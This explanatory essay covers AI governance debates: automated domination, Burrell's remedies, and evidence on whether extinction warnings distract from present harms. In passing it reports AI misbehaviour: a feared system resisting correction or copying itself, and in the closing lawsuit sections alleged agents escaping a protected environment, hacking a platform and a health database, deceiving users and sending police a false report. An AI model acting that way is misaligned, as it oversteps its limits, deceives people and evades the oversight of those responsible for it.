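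Domination means being subject to a power that can decide for you without giving you a say. This differs from unfairness. In an invented example, a city uses software to decide who gets housing benefit. Auditors find that it wrongly refuses 2% of eligible applicants. The software is fair by a common measure, because this rate is the same for men and women and for every ethnic group.

The software refuses one woman a benefit without giving a reason. The clerk can see the result but has no authority to change it, and nobody asked tenants what the rules should be. The city dominates her through the software, and this would be true even if the refusal were correct. Her neighbor, who got the benefit, is in the same position, since he could do nothing if the software refused him next year. Cutting the error rate to 1% would help many people but would give none of them a say. To give them one, the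 city would have to explain its decisions, let an official overrule the software and consult tenants about the rules.

Real cases are usually less clear-cut. Brauner and Chan recall that the Dutch tax authority, relying on risk profiles from AI systems, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and drove them into poverty. Those families had no effective say, but the accusations were also false, so critics could condemn the system without mentioning domination. The concept of domination is most useful where software is accurate and even-handed but something still seems wrong. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) make the related point that theorists who ask what entitles someone to make automated decisions often confuse this with whether the decisions are fair, accurate or efficient.

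Automation may also reduce domination, as Sparks and Jayaram argue in the case of government decisions. They accept, though, that human discretion can sometimes matter for freedom and equality. A program that applies published rules to everybody cannot refuse a claimant out of dislike, as a caseworker with wide discretion can. In the housing example, the woman would be no better off if an unaccountable clerk replaced the software. She needs a way to challenge the decision, whether a person or a program makes it.

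### What she wants instead

Burrell offered Hendrix several remedies, and said that most of them already exist somewhere:

- building AI tools for specific problems, such as diagnosing a disease
- consulting users and affected groups before, during and after the design of a system
- letting people who object to an automated decision have a person review it
- forbidding software to make certain decisions at all
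- making sure that people without technical degrees are in the room when governments regulate AI

Her example of human review is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. She slightly overstated its scope, because the right to human review covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Review also does little good if the reviewer approves whatever the software recommends. Still, it would directly help the woman in the housing case, and some people who fear extinction, such as Brauner and Chan, also call for meaningful human oversight of critical decisions.

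Burrell wants people without technical degrees included in discussions about AI because she thinks technologists can use complexity as a cover and ask the public to trust them about what a system does and how to regulate it. If only technologists are able to regulate AI, she said, perhaps people shouldn't use it in so many domains.

Burrell's proposal to build AI for specific domains is her most ambitious, and events since 2024 have made it seem to require giving up more. Claude Fable 5.2, which did acceptable work on many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, is a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not build specifically for architecture or game development. A society that had allowed only specialized tools would have had to do without it or build a separate system for each kind of work.

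But Burrell's main reason was that people have a much better chance of understanding and controlling a technology that does only one thing. Waymo's cars, for example, only drive, so outsiders can measure their safety in crashes per mile, and regulators could restrict them on freeways without restricting them elsewhere. No single number could measure the safety of a chatbot that writes code, gives medical advice and keeps lonely people company. But a technology with a narrow purpose can still do harm, as the Dutch risk profiles show.

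According to TIME, Google and Microsoft argued that the EU's strictest duties should fall on firms that apply AI to a high-risk purpose, not on those that build general models. Under that approach, a hospital that used a general model for diagnosis would bear most of the burden. Burrell instead wants the tool itself to be only for diagnosis.

Taken literally, this is more radical than the pause letter. If companies built only specialized tools, nobody would be building AGI, and the most common extinction scenario could not begin. Brauner and Chan also think narrow systems may be easier to control than general ones. But Burrell doesn't explain who would stop companies from building general models when customers will pay so much for them, or how.

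## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Burrell says the emergency tone of the extinction statement drowns out other conversations about AI, but she offers no measurements to show that anyone paid less attention to biased software or exploited workers after it came out. Many other critics made the same claim in 2023 without much more evidence. Researchers have since tried to test it, and their answer depends on whether they look at the attention of the public, funders or lawmakers.

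### The other critics

A prominent early version came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The pause letter had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, usually called "Stochastic Parrots". In their reply, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. According to DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell more bluntly called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have."

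Bender went further in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a Scientific American article written with the sociologist Alex Hanna. Burrell calls extinction speculative, whereas Bender and Hanna call the idea of rogue machines destroying humanity a "fantasy". They think company research reports, many of which they consider junk science, draw regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios and away from wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and software that helps employers underpay workers. They also deny that language models can reason, which is hard to reconcile with the freelance projects that AI agents now complete.

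The critics closest to Burrell are probably the philosopher Seth Lazar and two AI researchers, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), they accepted that a future system might go rogue. But they thought the greatest risks came from people who use technology to accumulate power and wealth, and noted that the executives who signed the extinction statement were best placed to do that. They also argued that a malicious person with AI's help would become dangerous well before an AI acting alone.

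Lazar and colleagues then presented the signatories with a dilemma. If they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centers. If they believed the danger was a long way off, more urgent harms should come first. This was a good challenge in 2023, when most signatories probably thought the danger was some way off. It is weaker against someone like Christiano, who sees a real chance of a takeover within a year.

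*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, explains in more detail than these critics do how one worry displaces another. They argue that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. Rules written for one danger may also make another worse. For example, a ban on publishing the inner workings of AI models might help prevent a rogue AI, but it could make the industry less transparent and protect monopolies. Richards and colleagues still want some research on extinction, and object only to making it a global priority.

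One of the four is a vice president at Google. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also argued that current problems deserved full attention and was skeptical of futuristic predictions. Burrell thought warnings of extinction had strategic value for people with money in AI. But the distraction claim can also be useful to them, because a company that opposes new limits on its next model can call the reasons for those limits speculative.

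People have continued to make this claim since the letters of 2023. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that fear of superintelligence diverts money and policy attention, helps the dominant companies capture their regulators, and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. He documents the harms and the concentration of computing power at some length, but gives no figures for how much money or attention is diverted. He also relies heavily on the absence of self-improving AI. That part of his case is now weaker, because Chen and colleagues have since had AI agents find better training methods for other models, although agents still don't redesign themselves without limit.

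### The case for working on both

Brauner and Chan, Swoboda and colleagues, and the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi all respond to the general claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. None of them mentions Burrell, so their replies apply to her only where she makes the same claim.

Brauner and Chan argue that present harms and extinction risk have some of the same causes. One is that nobody knows how to build AI that reliably does what its designers intend. They describe a health system's algorithm that was supposed to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but used past spending as a stand-in for need. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them. People who fear extinction worry about the same kind of mistake in a far more powerful system, which might pursue a stand-in for what people want and resist correction.

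The other shared cause is competition without much accountability. Brauner and Chan give the example of Microsoft, which rushed out a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted users. They propose remedies for both problems, including public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits of AI companies, and more money for safety and for research on social impacts. Audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and Brauner and Chan think future audits could catch a system that copies itself or evades human control.

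This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the two kinds of work are opposed. It is a weaker reply to Richards and colleagues, because problems with a common cause can still compete for the same budget. An auditor who spends a month checking whether a model can copy itself can't spend that month checking hiring software. Some present harms also don't share that cause. For example, a company that underpays the people who label its data isn't doing so because it has technical trouble getting AI to do what it intends.

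Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) find still more common ground in *Views on AI aren't binary*. They write that both communities think technology companies usually don't take ethics seriously, support many of the same policies, and worry that design flaws will be harder to fix later. On their account, the two communities disagree most about how likely AI is to escape human control, and their disagreements about money and urgency partly follow from that. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will regard almost any attention to it as a distraction.

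### Do people worry less about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants came from Prolific, a platform for online studies, in samples balanced by ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

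Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across topics.

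Participants then rated various outcomes. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each one or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this question mixed up different things. In the second, participants rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In the third, they answered all of these questions.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

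| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
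| Impact if they occur | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted people, most of these changes should be negative, but only one is. That drop, of 0.42, is the largest change in the table and narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The third experiment didn't reproduce it. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a true drop of that size unlikely, at least among Americans. The adjustment for multiple tests matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests about three would fall below 0.05 by chance.

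Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, even if they had just read about extinction.

The experiments have limits that matter for Burrell's argument. Participants saw five headlines once, whereas Burrell was writing about weeks of news coverage. The control group read nothing, but a newspaper story about extinction may replace one about facial recognition. The ratings also didn't force participants to choose between dangers, since they could give every one a nine out of ten. The first two experiments included rankings, which come closer to a choice, but the article's main results are about the ratings.

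### What about attention and money?

A legislature or a foundation does have to divide its time or money between present harms and extinction. Suppose a committee has time for ten hearings on AI and devotes all of them to present harms. If it then gives four to extinction, present harms lose four hearings even if every member is as worried about them as before. A survey of the members' concerns would miss the change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people who treat AI as humanlike, takes Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says it leaves open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

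Extinction talk could also make the committee more interested in AI generally. If it held 20 hearings, six of them on extinction, present harms would get 14, up from ten, but their share would fall from 100% to 70%. Critics who complain about lost attention rarely say whether they mean the amount or the share.

The main attempt to measure this is a December 2023 analysis cited by Swoboda and colleagues. It covers new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, and includes a comparison with environmentalism. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after the warnings of spring 2023, and prominent critics such as Bender gained followers faster. This doesn't quite show that people were paying more attention to present harms, because some may have followed Bender to watch her argue about extinction.

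The author also estimated how interest in extinction affected other searches, after allowing for interest in AI generally. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies) in interest in extinction went with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. These estimates are valid only if no omitted factor affected both kinds of search, and the author admits that one probably did. Copyright is also a poor measure because people search for it for many reasons unrelated to AI.

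Grant figures are more concrete. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how long. So the warnings didn't cause an immediate collapse in funding. But foundations can take many months to change course, and nobody knows what they would have given if the extinction statement had never appeared.

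The author discloses working on AI governance and being closer to the people worried about extinction. The analysis does include evidence for the other side. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks covered subjects related to extinction. The author counted this as weak evidence of crowding out, because an international summit has reason to concentrate on global dangers. The data end in 2023, before the louder warnings of 2026.

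### Did extinction take over lawmaking?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, the same month he signed several bills on deepfakes and digital replicas of actors. Swoboda and colleagues report that he feared SB 1047 would burden the state's AI companies and thought it overlooked smaller, specialized models that could be just as dangerous. They also mention President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud and job losses.

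This is decent evidence against the idea that concern about extinction dominates lawmaking. It is weaker evidence that the concern doesn't take up lawmakers' time, because legislators and their staff had to work on SB 1047 whether or not Newsom signed it. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there could be some distraction, but think critics haven't shown that it is significant. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

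Public officials were still taking action against present harms in the autumn of 2026, when company executives themselves were calling for a slowdown. On October 14, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida had brought a similar case in June.

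These cases fall on both sides of Burrell's contrast, and the lawyers evidently saw no need to choose between protecting teenagers now and guarding against systems that might be dangerous later. The attorneys general also complain about AI agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users, and Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the demands would restrict the development of self-improving AI unless its alignment with human values can be shown.

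Still, the cases don't show that legislators have enough time for both, because attorneys general can sue under existing consumer protection laws without waiting for new ones. The main allegations Bernard and Hendrix describe also include only some of the harms Burrell listed. Privacy is among them, but racial bias in facial recognition and the exploitation of workers are not. Perhaps harm to children gets officials' attention whatever else is in the news, while harm to badly paid data workers gets little. That would be a problem, but talk of extinction would not necessarily be its cause.

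### Using the warnings against the companies

On November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they rely partly on the companies' own acknowledgments that the technology could someday destroy humanity. Burrell thought such statements made people focus on the technology and forget who was running it, but the plaintiffs treat them as the companies' admissions. They argue that no other industry may treat the development of unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all."

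People who warn of extinction also cite events that have allegedly already happened. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident from July, when hundreds of AI agents allegedly escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. The plaintiffs say OpenAI took days to notice. They also describe an agent that got into an Australian government healthcare database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. If these allegations are accurate, loss of control is a present harm on a small scale.

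Burrell could also find support for her view in this lawsuit. The groups say they defend consumers and children, among other causes, yet their lawyers are working to stop future models. The full headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not bias or labor. On the other hand, the plaintiffs are challenging the power of the same companies she worried about, and they are asking for a stronger remedy than she did. Some of their evidence comes from the executives' warnings.
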